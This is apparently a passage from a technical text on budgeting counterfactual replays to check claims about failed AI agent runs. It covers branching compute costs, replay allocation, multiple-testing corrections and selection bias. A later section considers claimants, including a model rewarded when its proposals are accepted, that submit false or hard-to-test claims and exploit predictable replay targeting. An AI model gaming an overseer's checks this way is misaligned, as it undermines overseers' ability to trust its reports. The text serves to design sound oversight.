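In September 2026, Li and colleagues published an unusually complete breakdown of the compute that branching takes. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 24,000 attempts at software tasks. Their method, Counterfactual Rollout Replay, branched from up to four steps of each attempt, with one continuation per branch. Each training run took 321 H100-hours (hours on one Nvidia H100 processor): 164 for the original attempts, 133 for the branches and 24 for updating the model. Ordinary training on the same number of attempts took 188 H100-hours.

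The 133 hours of processor time covered at most 96,000 branches, so a branch averaged at least 5 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for a full attempt. A branch generated at least 440 tokens on average, compared with about 3,200 for a full attempt. Branches took more time than these token counts suggest because restoring the state was slow. In a timed batch, restoring took 51% of the extra time, the continuations took 40%, and running tests took 9%. Halving the length of the continuations would therefore have removed only about a fifth of the extra time.

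To test whether the branches were worth the computing time, Li and colleagues gave both methods 40.1 hours on the same eight processors, including all restores, tests, waiting and retries. The model trained with branches solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for the model trained the ordinary way. Ordinary training made 37,824 attempts in that time, but its score rose by only 0.6 points in the second half of the run, so the branches replaced extra attempts that were no longer helping much.

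The advantage depended on restoration using little compute. In a smaller experiment with 48 H100-hours per run, Li and colleagues multiplied the compute used for snapshots, restores and replay by two and by four.

| Cost of branching | Attempts completed | Score with branches | Score of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured cost | about 6,000 | 36.2% | 33.4% |
| Doubled | about 4,312 | 34.8% | 33.4% |
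| Quadrupled | about 2,760 | 33.2% | 33.4% |

The advantage disappeared somewhere between the doubled and quadrupled cost. Each score comes from a single random seed, and full-length runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8 points, so the exact break-even point is uncertain.

Li and colleagues also varied how they spread the branches, again with one seed and 48 H100-hours per run. The last column gives the training signal's strength relative to its noise, compared with ordinary training.

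| Branch points per attempt | Continuations per point | Score | Signal relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 36.2% | 2.1 times |
| 2 | 2 | 35.8% | 2.35 times |
| 1 | 4 | 35.0% | 2.8 times |
| 4 | 2 | 36.6% | 2.55 times |

With four branches per attempt, using them all at one step gave the clearest signal but the lowest score. Training benefits from rough information about many decisions, because errors average out over thousands of branches. An overseer judging one action should instead put all the replays at the disputed step. In the full-length runs, using four branch points raised the score by 5.3 points over using none, and using 16 raised it by 5.6, so most of the benefit came from the first four.

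All these scores measure how much branches improve training, not how often they lead to a correct verdict about an action. Branches can still improve training despite errors that would make a verdict wrong. When Li and colleagues replaced the output of 10% of replayed steps with output from other reruns, the score fell from 36.2% to 34.8%, which was still higher than the score from ordinary training.

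### Parallel replays and branches that never finish

Running replays in parallel saves waiting time, but each added worker helps less when the replays share the same processors. In a separate test by Li and colleagues, eight workers completed branches 4.25 times as fast as one worker, and 16 workers 4.46 times as fast, a gain of only 5% over eight. An overseer using a hosted model doesn't share a fixed set of processors in this way, but the provider limits how many requests a customer can send.

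The final check can take longer than the continuation. If the checker has to watch the service for ten minutes after the agent stops, as in the claim template, a four-minute continuation becomes a 14-minute replay. The machine time costs just over a cent, so the overseer can run these checks in parallel instead of shortening them.

A single stuck replay can delay the whole batch. If 5% of replays hang, a batch of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one that does. With a two-hour time limit, the verdict then takes two hours instead of 15 minutes. A shorter limit would reduce the delay, but it would also record slow successes as failures.

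Shared token budgets can also cut replays short. Graviet and Shah compared branching with starting again, giving each method a million tokens per trial. Starting again succeeded in 17 of 25 trials and branching in 6. The branching budget had to cover both the original attempt and its branches, and some branches ran out of tokens before finishing a repair. A replay that runs out of tokens does not show that the action failed, so the budget should cover a whole number of replays at their maximum length.

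Many replays cost less than the maximum because an agent that succeeds usually stops early. Suppose a replay from step 43 takes six more model calls ($0.13) if it succeeds and all 17 ($0.37) if it fails. If B succeeds 80% of the time and the original action 40%, a replay costs $0.18 on average for B and $0.27 for the original action.

### How many continuations per environment draw

The overseer can spend the same budget on many environment draws with few continuations each, or on few draws with many continuations each. Reusing a draw saves money when draws are expensive, such as when each one requires setting up a new cluster.

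Let c_d be the cost of a new draw and c_c the cost of a continuation. With k draws and m continuations on each, the total cost is k(c_d + mc_c). Write V_b for the variance between draws and V_w for the average variance within them. The variance of the estimated success probability is then (V_b + V_w/m)/k. For a budget of B, k is B/(c_d + mc_c), so the variance becomes

(c_d + mc_c)(V_b + V_w/m)/B.

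Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Two don't depend on m. The other two are mc_cV_b, which grows with m, and c_dV_w/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of continuations per draw is

m = √[(c_d/c_c) × (V_w/V_b)].

In the earlier example of fast and slow machines, V_w was 0.20 and V_b was 0.04. If a new draw costs four times as much as a continuation, m is √(4 × 5), or about 4.5. The table shows what you can buy for the cost of 80 continuations.

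| Continuations per draw | Draws | Total continuations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 12.2 points |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 9.5 points |
| 6 | 8 | 48 | 9.6 points |
| 16 | 4 | 64 | 11.5 points |
| 76 | 1 | 76 | 20.6 points |

The most precise design uses an intermediate number of draws and an intermediate number of continuations. The overseer doesn't need to know the variances exactly, because any m from 3 to 7 gives a variance within about 5% of the minimum.

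The restoration method can change the best number of continuations per draw, m. Suppose each new draw means re-executing the 42 recorded actions on a new machine, which takes 210 seconds, and each continuation takes 255 seconds. If the overseer wants to save time, the formula gives m = 2.0. If a snapshot loads on the new machine in one second instead, the formula gives m = 0.14, which rounds up to one continuation per draw.

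A similar calculation divides replays between the two actions in a contrast claim, giving each a number proportional to √(outcome variance / cost per replay). Suppose B succeeds 80% of the time and the original action 40%, with the average costs above. The original action's outcomes vary more, but its replays also cost more, and these effects nearly cancel, so an equal split is close to ideal. If the original action succeeded only 5% of the time, B should get about 2.6 times as many replays. The success rates are unknown beforehand, so the overseer would need a small pilot before departing from an equal split.

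### Ending continuations early

The overseer could also stop each continuation after a few steps and use a predictor, such as another language model, to estimate the chance that the agent would have succeeded. At step 43, stopping after five model calls would cost $0.10 instead of $0.37, not counting the predictor, and would avoid the final check.

A good predictor reduces noise as well as computation. Suppose B succeeds 80% of the time. After five steps, the agent has a 95% chance of success in half the continuations and a 65% chance in the other half. A perfect predictor would output 0.95 or 0.65, with a variance of 0.0225, while the actual outcomes, scored as 1 or 0, have a variance of 0.16.

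However, real predictors can be biased. For $7.50, the overseer could run 20 full continuations, with a standard error of 9 points, or 72 shortened ones, with a standard error of 2 points. If the predictor is 10 points too optimistic on average, the shortened continuations have a typical error of about 10 points, slightly more than the 9 points for full ones. Their confidence interval would be narrow but centred on the wrong value. Quadrupling the budget cuts the typical error to 4.5 points for full continuations but leaves it at about 10 for shortened ones.

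For a contrast claim, the predictor's bias cancels only if it is the same after both actions. This seems unlikely for a rollback and a restart. A predictor may overrate the rollback because the configuration file has been restored, even though the server has not loaded it.

The overseer can remove the bias by running a random subset of the continuations to the end and using them to correct the predictions, as with a learned environment model. But the cost of those full continuations can cancel the savings from shortening the rest. If the predictor's only fault is a constant bias, the combined method beats running every continuation to the end only when the fraction of outcome variance that the predictions explain is larger than the cost of a shortened continuation as a fraction of a full one. In the example, the predictions explain 14% of the variance (0.0225/0.16) and a shortened continuation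 costs 28% as much as a full one, so the overseer should run every continuation to the end. Compared with doing that, the best mixture would save only 5% if the predictions explained half the variance, and 27% if they explained 80%.

Li and colleagues ran the hidden tests on the unfinished code in their shortened branches instead of using a predictor. But a half-finished repair may fail tests that the completed one would pass. They judged the shortened branches by the trained model's score, which doesn't measure how often the early test result agreed with the final one.

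Stopping early adds no bias when nothing the agent does later can change the result. For example, if the agent has permanently deleted data the checker needs, the overseer can record a failure immediately.

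## Dividing a replay budget among many claims

An overseer of many agents may have hundreds of claims to test, each about a different failed run, and too little money for 18 replays per claim. Even a cheap replay is worth buying only if its result could change what the overseer does.

### What one replay is worth

Suppose the overseer wants to add an alternative action to the agent's standing instructions if its success probability p is above 0.5. Adopting the action gains S(p − 0.5), where the stake S reflects, for example, how often the situation comes up. Rejecting it gains nothing. The overseer doesn't know p, so it should adopt the action when m, the average of p under its current beliefs, is above 0.5.

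A replay moves this average to m₁ after a success or m₀ after a failure. The value of the replay is the average gain from deciding afterwards minus the gain from deciding now:

V = P(success) × S max(0, m₁ − 0.5) + P(failure) × S max(0, m₀ − 0.5) − S max(0, m − 0.5).

The table applies this to three claims, with beliefs in the form of the beta distributions used earlier.

| Action | Beliefs | Stake | Average now | After a success | After a failure | Value of one replay |
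|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Beta(9, 1) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Port change | Beta(1, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.083 |
| Cache flush | Beta(5, 5) | 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.091 |

The overseer will adopt the rollback whatever its next replay shows, so that replay is worth nothing. The port change has an even chance of succeeding in its replay, and a success would lead the overseer to adopt it for an average gain of 1/6, so the replay is worth 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. One result would barely change the overseer's beliefs about the cache flush, but the stakes of that decision are four times as high.

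If all replays cost the same, the cache flush should come first. If its replay costs twice as much, it returns 0.045 per unit of money, and the port change should come first. Cost differences this large are realistic, since in the earlier example a branch at step 5 cost 2.7 times as much as one at step 43. The overseer can use the same calculation to decide when to stop buying replays. If a stake of 1 is worth $10, a replay of the port change is worth $0.83, so it is worth buying at step 43, where it would cost $0.37, but not at step 5, where it would cost $1.00.

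Looking only one replay ahead undervalues replaying the rollback. Nine failures in a row would lower its average success probability to 9/19, or 47%, and the overseer would then reject it. Under these beliefs, the chance of that is 1 in 48,620, and even knowing p exactly would be worth about 0.0001 times the stake, so the error matters only when the stake is enormous.

The same shortcut does more harm to the port change. After one success, its average is 2/3. One failure would bring it back to exactly 0.5, so the next replay appears to be worth nothing and the overseer would stop. But two failures in a row (probability 1/6) would lower the average to 0.4, and the overseer would then avoid an action with an average loss of 0.1. A plan to run up to two more replays is therefore worth 1/60, or about 0.017. To avoid the problem, the overseer can also calculate the value of batches of, say, two,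 five and ten replays, and divide each batch's value by the share of the budget it would use.

### Finding the best of several actions

These calculations need a prior and a stake for every claim. Most allocation methods need neither, because they are designed for a simpler goal, such as finding the action with the highest success probability. Equal allocation is the natural baseline, but it gives clearly bad actions as many replays as those close to the best.

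Chen, Lin and Yücesan (2000), in *Simulation Budget Allocation for Further Enhancing the Efficiency of Ordinal Optimization*, developed a method called optimal computing budget allocation, which aims to maximise the chance of picking the best option with a fixed number of simulations. Let b be the best action, σ_j² = p_j(1 − p_j) the outcome variance of action j, and δ_j = p_b − p_j its distance from the best. In the closed form given in *Convergence Rate Analysis for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Algorithms* (2022), the number of replays N_j for every other action is proportional to

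σ_j²/δ_j²,

and the number for the best action is proportional to

σ_b √(Σ σ_j²/δ_j⁴), with the sum over all the other actions.

An action half as far from the best gets four times as many replays. The table divides 400 replays among five actions.

| Success probability | Equal allocation | Optimal allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 167 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 190 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 80 | 14 |
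| 0.2 | 80 | 4 |

The chance of picking the wrong action, estimated with the normal approximation, falls from about 7% to about 2%. With only 200 replays, it falls less, from about 15% to 12%, because some weaker actions get so few replays that one of them can look best by luck.

The success probabilities are unknown at the start, so the overseer has to estimate the shares along the way. *Simulation Strategies for an Efficient Local Search to solve Stochastic Scheduling Problems* (2026) describes a procedure that first simulates every option a few times. It then repeatedly calculates the shares from the results so far and distributes a small batch of simulations accordingly, until the budget runs out. With only two options, each should get simulations in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. The paper notes that this method rules out giving both options the same random numbers,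 since unequal numbers of simulations can't form pairs.

Because each outcome is either 0 or 1, an action that fails in all five initial replays has an estimated variance of zero. The rule then allocates it no more replays, although its success probability could still be as high as 45%. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each action's counts keeps the estimated variance above zero.

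An overseer who cares more about the error rate than the budget can instead replay until the best action is clear. Researchers study this as best-arm identification with fixed confidence. (An "arm" is an option, after the arms of slot machines.) In *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016), Garivier and Kaufmann worked out how many trials this must take. They measure how quickly results from an action with success probability p rule out another value q by

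d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If a method guarantees an error rate of at most δ whatever the success probabilities are, its average number of replays is at least T* × d(δ, 1 − δ). T* measures the difficulty of the problem:

1/T* = max over shares w of min over j ≠ b and λ of [w_b d(p_b, λ) + w_j d(p_j, λ)].

The inner minimum corresponds to the rival that is hardest to rule out, and the outer maximum corresponds to the shares that make ruling it out easiest. For an error rate of 5%, d(δ, 1 − δ) is 2.65. With two actions that succeed 80% and 50% of the time, T* is 19.7, so the overseer needs at least 52 replays on average. With rates of 80% and 70%, the average is at least about 390. That is more than a fixed design would need if someone knew the rates in advance, because the guarantee must also hold for rates that are closer together.

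Garivier and Kaufmann's method, Track-and-Stop, estimates the ideal shares from the results so far, keeps the actual shares close to them, and stops when the evidence against every rival is strong enough. As the permitted error rate approaches zero, its average number of replays approaches the minimum. No equally complete answer existed for a fixed budget when *Open Problem* (2023) listed the question as unsolved.

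### Sorting claims into true and false

An overseer with claims about 200 different runs wants a verdict on each claim. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare finding the best options to a contest, and judging each option against a threshold to an exam, which any number of candidates can pass. A claim is hard to judge when its success probability is close to the threshold θ, regardless of how it compares with the other claims.

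Their method first replays every claim once. The next replay then always goes to the claim with the smallest value of

√T_i × (|p̂_i − θ| + ε),

where T_i is the number of replays so far, p̂_i the observed success rate, and ε a margin within which mistakes don't matter. In the long run, the number of replays is inversely proportional to the square of the distance from the threshold. The thresholds may differ between claims.

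Suppose the overseer must judge 20 claims against a threshold of 50%, using 200 replays. Eighteen of the actions succeed either 5% or 95% of the time, one succeeds 65% of the time, and one 35%. With ten replays each, the overseer gets 0.34 verdicts wrong on average, nearly all of them on the two claims close to the threshold. The inverse-square rule gives 5 or 6 replays to each clear claim and 50 to each close one, which reduces the average to about 0.05. A real overseer doesn't know in advance which claims are close, so its errors will fall somewhat less.

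Locatelli and colleagues summarise the difficulty of the whole set of claims by

H = Σ (|p_i − θ| + ε)⁻².

They prove that the chance of at least one wrong verdict falls exponentially with T/H, where T is the total number of replays, and that no method can do better except in constants and slowly growing terms. The constants are too large for planning. For the 20 claims, H is 178 (with ε = 0), and their upper bound on that chance only drops below 100% after about 31,000 replays. The theory is a good guide to which claim to replay next, but not to how many replays to run.

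Avoiding even a single error can be a poor goal. Suppose one action succeeds 51% of the time and another 70%, again with a threshold of 0.5. If ε is zero, the inverse-square rule would assign 499 of 500 replays to the first action and one to the second. The verdict on the first would still be close to a coin toss, and the verdict on the second would be wrong 30% of the time.

Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, minimise the expected number of wrong verdicts instead. Their ideal allocation, for known distances Δ_i from the threshold, equalises

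T_iΔ_i² + ln(1/Δ_i)

across all the claims that receive replays. This gives 424 replays to the 51% action and 76 to the 70% one, enough to make an error about the latter very unlikely. Since the distances are unknown in practice, their method gives the next replay to the claim with the smallest value of αT_i(p̂_i − θ)² + ½ ln T_i, where α is a constant.

They also show that equal allocation can need a larger budget, by a factor proportional to the number of claims. Their method is optimal up to constant factors, but these are even larger than in the previous result. With α = 1/20, the theorem applies only with at least 801 replays per claim, and it compares the method with an ideal one that has 1/128,160 of the budget. The support for using the method with a few thousand replays comes from their simulations, in which it did better than the earlier rule. For overseers with beta priors, Tao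 and colleagues point to a related heuristic, the optimistic knowledge gradient, which ranks claims by the more favourable of the two possible next results instead of the average. It therefore doesn't abandon a claim just because one more replay appears to be worth nothing.

### False confirmations among many claims

Suppose the overseer tests 200 claims, of which 20 are true, and each test has a 5% chance of confirming a false claim and an 80% chance of confirming a true one. On average, the tests confirm 16 true claims and 9 false ones, so 36% of the confirmed claims are false, even though each test has the error rate the overseer chose. If 100 of the 200 claims were true, only about 6% of the confirmed claims would be false.

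The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of claims. The chance of even one false confirmation is then at most 5%. Holm's version, which is slightly more lenient, compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of claims, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold. Canale and Soulis used it on their 78 comparisons between diagnosing models. If all the models were equally good, about four of those comparisons would look significant by chance. Without the correction, Grok 4.7 would have counted as significantly better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came ninth.

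An overseer who can tolerate a few false confirmations can control the false discovery rate, the average share of confirmed claims that are false. In the standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995), the overseer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and confirms the first k claims. If the tests are independent, this keeps the false discovery rate at or below q. With q = 5% and five p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.20, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the overseer confirms three claims, whereas a Bonferroni correction at 5% would confirm only the first.

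The table gives the number of replays needed for the 200 claims, assuming true claims have a success probability of 0.8 and false ones 0.5. All three rules have 80% power by the normal approximation.

| Correction | Error rate allowed per claim | Replays per claim | False among confirmed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15 | 9 of 25 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 5% | about 0.4% | 31 | 0.8 of 17 |
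| Bonferroni | 0.025% | 48 | 0.05 of 16 |

Replaying every claim only a few times is almost useless under these corrections. A claim that succeeds in all five of its replays has a p-value of 3.1%, so with 200 claims the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could confirm such claims only if there were at least 125 of them.

Ordinary p-values are also invalid if the overseer uses the results to choose which claim to replay next, as the allocation methods above require. The e-values from the sequential tests remain valid. In the e-value version of the procedure, the overseer sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and confirms the first k claims, where k is the largest number for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(kq). This works whenever the overseer stops, and even if the tests are dependent, for example because several alternatives share the same control replays. The 16th-ranked of 200 claims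 needs an e-value of 250, while a single claim tested alone would need only 20. With the earlier bets of 1.6 and 0.4, a true claim takes about 29 replays on average to reach 250.

Claims may also arrive one at a time and need a verdict before the next one appears. One simple rule assigns each claim a share of the 5% in advance, then multiplies that share by one more than the number of claims confirmed so far. If the overseer expects 200 claims and divides the 5% equally, the first gets an error rate of 0.025%, and a claim that arrives after 16 confirmations gets about 0.43%. The multiplication is safe because one false confirmation among 17 raises the false discovery rate less than one on its own. If nobody knows how many claims will come, the shares can shrink over time, provided they never total more than 5%.

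### Why the winner looks better than it is

Choosing the alternative that succeeded most often in replays also introduces a bias. Suppose the overseer replays five alternatives five times each, and all have a true success rate of 50%. The best of the five will have an observed success rate of 75% on average, and in 15% of cases it will succeed every time. With 20 replays each, its observed rate still averages about 63%.

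Canale and Soulis report that if one picks, for every failed run, the model whose correction succeeded most often, the agents succeed in 72.3% of continuations, compared with 55.8% for Grok 4.7's corrections. They warn that this selection uses knowledge of the outcomes. Some of the difference must be luck, because the same five continuations are used both to choose the correction and to measure its success. Results for single runs are very noisy in this benchmark. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 runs a second time, its average score changed by 3.5 points, but its score on an individual run changed by 21 points on average.

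The remedy is to run fresh replays of the winner and ignore the ones used to select it. If the overseer picked the action for its advantage over the control, the control needs fresh replays too, because the largest differences tend to occur where the control did badly by chance.

Adaptive allocation can also make abandoned actions look worse than they are. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. The overseer replays it twice, stops if both replays fail, and otherwise runs eight more. The observed success rate averages 40%, because two early failures end the replays and leave the rate at 0%, while two early successes are averaged with eight more replays.

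The overseer can test claims in two stages, using fresh replays in the second. For the 200 claims above, the overseer could first replay each one five times and keep those with at least four successes. On average, this leaves about 15 true claims and 34 false ones. The overseer then runs 20 fresh replays of each remaining claim and confirms those with at least 15 successes. The two stages take about 1,970 replays in total and confirm about 12 true claims and 0.7 false ones. Dividing 2,000 replays equally, ten per claim, and requiring at least nine successes would confirm about 7.5 true claims and 1.9 false ones.

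### Cheap signals for choosing what to replay

Five replays per claim may still be too many, especially if a claim says only that something went wrong and any of 60 steps might have caused it. The overseer would like to identify which steps are worth replaying without much computation.

*Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) presents a predictor that takes milliseconds and needs no replays to make a prediction. It scores each event in a run, such as a message or tool call, using 13 features, including the event's position in the network of messages, its novelty and signs of uncertainty. On types of run absent from its training data, its top five events included 93% of those it should have found, compared with 73% for a simpler version.

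The 93% is less impressive given how the correct answers were determined. They came from deleting an event and replaying the rest deterministically. An event's score combined the change in the outcome with changes in the state and in the course of the run, so a deletion could score highly without turning a failure into a success. Deleting an action is also different from replacing it with a better one, and Cha and colleagues exclude random replays.

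Picking five events at random already found 45%, which suggests that each run had only about 11 candidates. In a 60-step run, five random picks would find 8%. Most of the runs were converted from question-answering and programming datasets. On the programming runs, the score rose from 0% to 100% when Cha and colleagues replaced the simpler predictor, which suggests that the important events in those runs have an easily recognisable form.

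A harder test used 184 failed runs in which people had marked the decisive step. Cha and colleagues retrained a predictor on these labels, using the features that were available. Its first choice matched the marked step in 37% of the shorter runs, which averaged 9 steps, and 24% of the longer ones, which averaged 52. Random choice would have matched in 13.5% and 5%. Features that take little compute can therefore help predict where people think a run went wrong, but this test didn't measure whether changing those steps would help.

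Zhang's test of replacement actions on 30 failed runs, described earlier, did measure that. The earlier result was for the step where the agent was least confident, but Zhang also tried other ways of choosing among the same four steps of each run. The table shows success rates and differences in percentage points, with intervals adjusted for multiple comparisons.

| How the step was chosen | Original action | Selected alternative | Gain over original action | Gain over alternative at random step |
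|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's lowest confidence | 1.7% | 10.2% | +8.5 (0.6 to 20.6) | +3.3 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| Lowest score from a judging model | 5.4% | 10.4% | +5.0 (−0.2 to 13.5) | +3.5 (0.0 to 9.0) |
| At random | 3.8% | 6.9% | +3.1 (−1.7 to 11.7) | |

The gain of 8.54 points over control replays shows that the procedure found better actions, but it also finds them at random steps. Testing whether low confidence helps choose which steps to replay therefore requires comparing the alternatives selected at low-confidence steps with those selected at random steps. The low-confidence group succeeded in 49 of 480 continuations and the random group in 33 of 480, a difference of 3.33 points that could be due to chance. Judging from the width of the interval, it would take very roughly 175 failed runs to detect a difference of this size reliably.

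Zhang also splits the 8.54 points into three parts. Applying the same procedure at an average step would have gained 3.75 points. Another 2.45 come from the original actions doing worse than usual at the low-confidence steps, which makes any alternative look better. Only the remaining 2.34 come from alternatives that succeeded more often than those at the average step, and the interval for this part also includes zero.

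Replays may be more useful for choosing the alternative action than for choosing the step, though this result is also fragile. With the original four steps per run, choosing the action by replay counts gained 7.5 points (0.8 to 16.7) over taking the first alternative the agent had generated. When Zhang allowed all eligible steps and ran new replays on the same 30 failures, the gain was only 0.8 points (−1.3 to 3.8).

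Agreement between several diagnosing models is another signal that takes little compute to obtain. In Canale and Soulis's benchmark, repairs at the step most often named by the other models scored +48.1 points, compared with +30.5 at other steps. This may partly be because models agree more on easy cases. GPT-6 Astra chose the majority's step more often than any other model, in 87% of runs, but ranked eighth for successful repairs. An overseer also has reason not to pick the last step by default, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored +28.1 when it had to repair the final step and +45.2 when it could choose freely.

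Screening is safer with a map of which events can influence which others, because the map excludes only steps that could not have affected the failure. Li and colleagues, in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, used such a map to more than halve the number of replays without missing any repairs in 90 simulated cases. They also tested pairs of events, because some failures can be repaired only by two corrections together, and then every claim that a single correction would have worked is false. But when they hid a random 10% of the map's links, the method found the complete set of repairs in only 55% of cases. An agent's log rarely records every link. For example, it may not show that a step read a file that another step had changed much earlier.

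The results of the first replays can also help choose the next ones. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model name a suspect step, test a correction by replay, and use the result to revise the diagnosis. They report that on four benchmarks it located faulty steps better than other methods that used the same diagnosing model.

Any signal the overseer uses to choose steps needs a test against chance. In *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), a study of training agents over many turns, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues warn that concentrating on a few turns can miss others that matter. They propose a control that shuffles the signal's scores between turns but keeps them equally concentrated. If the shuffled scores work equally well, the signal's choice of turns has added nothing. An overseer can run the same control by spending part of the replay budget on steps chosen with shuffled scores.

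### Correcting a predictor with random replays

A random sample of replays can correct a biased predictor across many claims, just as full continuations can correct predictions for shortened ones. Suppose 1,000 claims are waiting, and the overseer wants the average success probability of the proposed alternatives to decide whether this source of claims deserves attention. The predictor gives each claim i an estimate f_i, and the overseer replays n random claims once each, with outcomes Y_i. The corrected average over all N claims is

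(1/N) Σ f_i + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i),

where the first sum covers all the claims and the second only those in the sample. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

If the predictions average 60% across all claims, but in a random sample of 100 claims they average 58% and only 45% of replays succeed, the corrected average is 60 − (58 − 45) = 47%. As before, the predictor's quality affects only the precision. If the difference between outcome and prediction, Y_i − f_i, has a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 4 points, compared with about 5 points without the predictor. A predictor with unpredictable errors could make the estimate less precise, but a suitable weight on the predictions prevents this.

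Active inference goes further and replays uncertain claims more often. The overseer gives each claim a probability π_i of being replayed, and calculates

(1/N) Σ [f_i + (I_i/π_i)(Y_i − f_i)],

where I_i is 1 if the overseer replays claim i and 0 otherwise. A claim with a 10% chance of replay counts ten times when it is chosen, on behalf of similar claims that were not. The estimate is unbiased as long as every claim has some chance of replay and the overseer records the probabilities.

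The standard error is lowest when the probability of replaying each claim is proportional to the typical size of the predictor's error on it. Suppose this size is 0.5 for half the claims and 0.1 for the rest. Spreading 100 replays evenly gives a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, while using 83 of them on the uncertain half gives 3.0. This improvement disappears if the predictor is confidently wrong, because its worst errors are then in claims the overseer rarely replays, and each of those gets a large weight when it is replayed.

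These methods correct an average rather than the verdict on any particular claim, but the random replays can also reveal true claims that a predictor misses. Suppose the predictor flags 40 of the 200 claims, including 12 of the 20 true ones. An overseer who replays only flagged claims will never learn about the other 8. If the overseer also replays 20 of the 160 unflagged claims at random, the sample will contain one of the 8 on average, and none about a third of the time. Because a small sample can miss these claims, the overseer needs to keep sampling at random as new claims arrive, particularly if claimants can learn which kinds of claim get replayed.

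## Checking claims from a party with a stake in the verdict

Unlike the critic in the earlier examples, many claimants have something to gain from the verdict. They include a company that sells repair advice, an engineer who wants someone else to take the blame for an outage, and a model whose training rewards it whenever an overseer accepts its proposals. These claimants choose their claims with the test in mind, so the test affects which claims the overseer receives.

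### How the test changes the claims

Suppose the critic earns $10 whenever the overseer confirms one of its claims with the 18-replay test. The test confirms 87% of claims if the action succeeds 80% of the time, and 4.8% if it succeeds half the time. A correct claim earns the critic about $8.70 on average, and a wrong one earns $0.48. If submitting claims is free, the critic gains by submitting every wrong claim it can think of. In the earlier example with 180 false claims and 20 true ones, the tests confirmed 9 false claims and 16 true ones on average. If critics add another 800 false claims, the tests will confirm an average of 49 false claims and the same 16 true ones.

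In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) study this problem with a drug company and a regulator. They point out that a lower standard of evidence encourages the company to run more trials of drugs that are less likely to work. In the example with the overseer and the critic, a charge of $0.50 per claim makes wrong claims unprofitable. The overseer could also charge the critic for the replays, about $7 at step 43, and a correct claim would still earn about $2. But if the overseer accepted claims after a single successful replay, a wrong claim would be worth $5, and the $0.50 charge would not deter wrong claims.

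Bates and colleagues design payments that depend on the strength of the evidence. The bets from the sequential tests can set such payments. The critic stakes $1, each success multiplies the stake by 1.6 and each failure by 0.4, and the critic receives whatever is left after five replays. On average, the critic gets back $1 if the action succeeds half the time and $4.65 if it succeeds 80% of the time. Both sides have to agree on the terms before the first replay, as in the contracts of *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026).

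The overseer can also learn something about a critic's private beliefs from which terms it accepts. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proposes a menu of tests at different prices. For example, the overseer might offer two contracts on the same test, one with a $2 fee and a $10 reward for passing, the other with a $5 fee and a $14 reward. A critic expects to gain from the $2 contract only if it believes its chance of passing is above 20%, and prefers the $5 one only if it believes that chance is above 75%. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) analyses how the p-value threshold affects whether a claimant takes part and what it reports, and checks its model on drug-approval data.

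A critic may also prefer claims that are hard to test. It can object to early steps, where a replay takes more resources, or to steps that depend on outside services the overseer can't restore. It can also describe the alternative action vaguely and decide later what it meant. Charging the critic for the resources its replays actually use removes the advantage of objecting to early steps. To counter the other two tactics, the overseer can refuse to confirm any claim that leaves part of the template blank or that no replay can test.

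### Random and targeted selection

An overseer with 200 claims to check and money for 40 replays might always choose the claims with the latest branch points, because those replays cost least. A critic who learns this rule can put 30 false claims at early steps, and the overseer will replay none of them. If the overseer picks 40 at random instead, it will replay six of the false claims on average, and the critic can't predict which ones.

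Targeting is still useful because some claims matter more or look more doubtful than others. The overseer can keep most of that benefit by giving claims different chances of replay. For example, a 50% chance for 50 doubtful claims and a 10% chance for the other 150 again gives 40 replays on average. Averages over the claims then need the same weights as in active inference. The critic must submit its claims before the draw and must not be able to predict or influence the draw.

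Every claim should have some chance of being replayed. If the overseer never replays a claim, the critic's payment for it can't depend on whether the action works. A critic who says the rollback succeeds 90% of the time then earns the same amount whether they believe 90% or 30%. Penalties on other claims don't help, because the critic can be honest about those.

### Scoring a probability with one replay

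Fining the critic whenever a replay fails would punish honest claims, since an action with an 80% chance of success fails one time in five. A critic who makes ten such claims, each replayed once, has an 89% chance of at least one fine. Critics would soon stop proposing anything that might fail, including a rollback that doubles the agent's success rate. Paying only for successes would encourage overstated claims, because the critic loses nothing by stating 99% every time.

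A proper scoring rule is a payment that gives a forecaster the best average result for stating its true belief. One example is the Brier score, which penalises a stated probability q by (q − Y)², where Y is the replay's outcome (1 or 0). If the true success probability is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

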